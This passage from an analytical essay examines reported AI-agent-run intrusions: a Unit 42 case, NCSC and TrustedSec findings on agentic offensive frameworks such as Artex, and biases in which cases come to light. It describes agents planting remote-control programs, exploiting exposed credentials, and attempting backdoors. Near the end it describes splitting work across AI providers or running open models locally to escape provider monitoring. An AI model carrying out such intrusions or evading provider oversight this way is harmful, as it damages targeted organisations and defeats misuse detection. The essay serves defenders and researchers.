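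The second step resembles W→D in the six-node network, where a password sits in a settings file. The credential store in the third step was a choke point on this path. Removing the tokens from the code would have cut the path, although the agents might have found another.

The attacker tried to plant hidden access in the files that define the company's cloud systems, but a fixed rule blocked unapproved changes to those files. Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day*, a German analysis of the report, considers this its most valuable detail, because any software team can switch on such a rule in an afternoon. The advice is good, but the rule blocked only one edge in the attack graph, and the attacker kept access in five other ways.

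The evidence that AI ran the attack is weaker than the headlines suggested. Cornelißen goes too far, though, in objecting that it rests on the word of an extortionist, who told Unit 42 during negotiations about using frontier models and specialised attack software. In their report, Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026) also list traces of the attack: simultaneous calls to several models, structured notes that agents passed to one another, and scripts that appear to be AI-written. These traces support the use of agents, but they don't show how capable the models were or how often they needed help.

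A diagram in the report puts a person above five kinds of agent. According to Cornelißen, this person set the goals, judged which paths were promising and took up tasks that had got stuck. Unit 42 estimates that human attackers would have needed about two weeks. A day after publication, Unit 42 corrected the report to say that this was not a ransomware attack. The attacker demanded a ransom, but nothing in the report indicates that any data was encrypted.

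In November 2026, Unit 42 followed this single case with a broader study, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), which found that the attackers used standard tools and left distinctive traces. The study covers more than ten campaigns between July and September, according to *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026). In every campaign, the attackers first planted a remote-control program on a web server through a vulnerable application, then let an agent take over. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, or roughly one every ten seconds.

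These agents were working inside networks, which few of the accounts banned by Anthropic had tried to do. Attackers may have changed their methods in the months between the two studies. The studies also used different evidence, since Anthropic searched its own customers' accounts and Unit 42 investigated attacks on victims.

### Known weaknesses and a large volume of attempts

On November 24, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* addressed attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", scaffolds originally built for penetration tests. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September and named Artex as the main framework.

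The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new capability. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that attackers can now work faster and more persistently at low cost by combining these tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents quickly tried one internet-facing service after another. Some services went down, and some compromised systems became footholds for further attacks by agents or people.

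*Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, published five days earlier by TrustedSec, a security company that does penetration tests, explains why persistence works. Attackers used to concentrate on flaws in widely used products, because one exploit would work on thousands of targets. A company's own web application might contain worse flaws, but finding them could take a skilled person hours and would give access to only one company. Many such applications were therefore safe mainly because nobody had looked for their flaws. An agent can do this work with little human effort, following up odd responses, adjusting its next request and testing any password it finds.

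More attempts do not help an agent that keeps repeating the same mistaken idea. TrustedSec adds that agents can spend a lot of money investigating false positives.

Making many attempts also makes attackers easier to notice. TrustedSec cites cases from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) in which Artex rapidly tested cloud permissions and left hundreds of log entries while trying to run commands on a web server. As in the earlier calculation for the six-node network, repeated attempts help the attacker much less if defenders who notice a failed attempt can block the attacker permanently.

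Keeping an attacker out for good is difficult. TrustedSec says security teams used to routinely block addresses that kept attacking them, but many stopped because attackers changed addresses and the blocks were a nuisance to manage. TrustedSec argues that companies now tolerate too much noisy scanning, partly because they invite outside researchers to look for flaws. Companies could tell those researchers which systems they may test automatically and how fast, so that heavy traffic from anyone else would stand out.

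TrustedSec also recommends fixed controls that limit what an intruder gains from each success, such as barriers between parts of a network and credentials with narrow permissions. In the Unit 42 case, a token that opened only one minor system would not have let the intruder go any further.

### Easy targets and missing cases

The NCSC's finding describes what attackers have needed so far. An intruder who can choose among thousands of organisations has little reason to spend 15 hours looking for an unusual route into one when another has left its passwords in its code. Easy targets therefore make up a large share of known intrusions, and intruders used simple methods against them because those were enough. Whitehouse wrote in mid-November that the flaws agents were finding were "low sophistication and well understood". Such findings are useful for deciding what to repair first, but they are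 weak evidence about how a well-defended network would fare.

An attacker who wants one particular organisation cannot move on to an easier one. Among the AI cases, GTG-1002 comes closest to this situation, since people chose its targets for their value. But its models were over a year older than those that solved Zero Energy, and Anthropic does not describe the defences its agents met.

Published cases are also mostly ones that somebody detected. Suppose noisy and quiet intrusions are equally common, and investigators discover 60% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones. Noisy intrusions would then make up 86% of known cases. The agents in these reports may therefore look clumsier than agents in general. Most failures are also missing from the record, because a company whose firewall stopped an agent at the first attempt usually has nothing to report.

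Investigators who find an intrusion may not recognise that AI was involved. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes one case as unusual because the attackers' software was still on a device the company could examine. In many other incidents, AI assistance leaves no visible trace in the security data, so Sophos thinks attackers use AI more often than any security company can prove.

Anthropic could reconstruct the 2025 campaign in detail because the group had used its service, but it could see only what passed through Claude. Irregular points out that attackers can divide the work among several AI companies' models so that each company sees only part of it. Attackers who run an open model on their own machines leave no records with any AI company.
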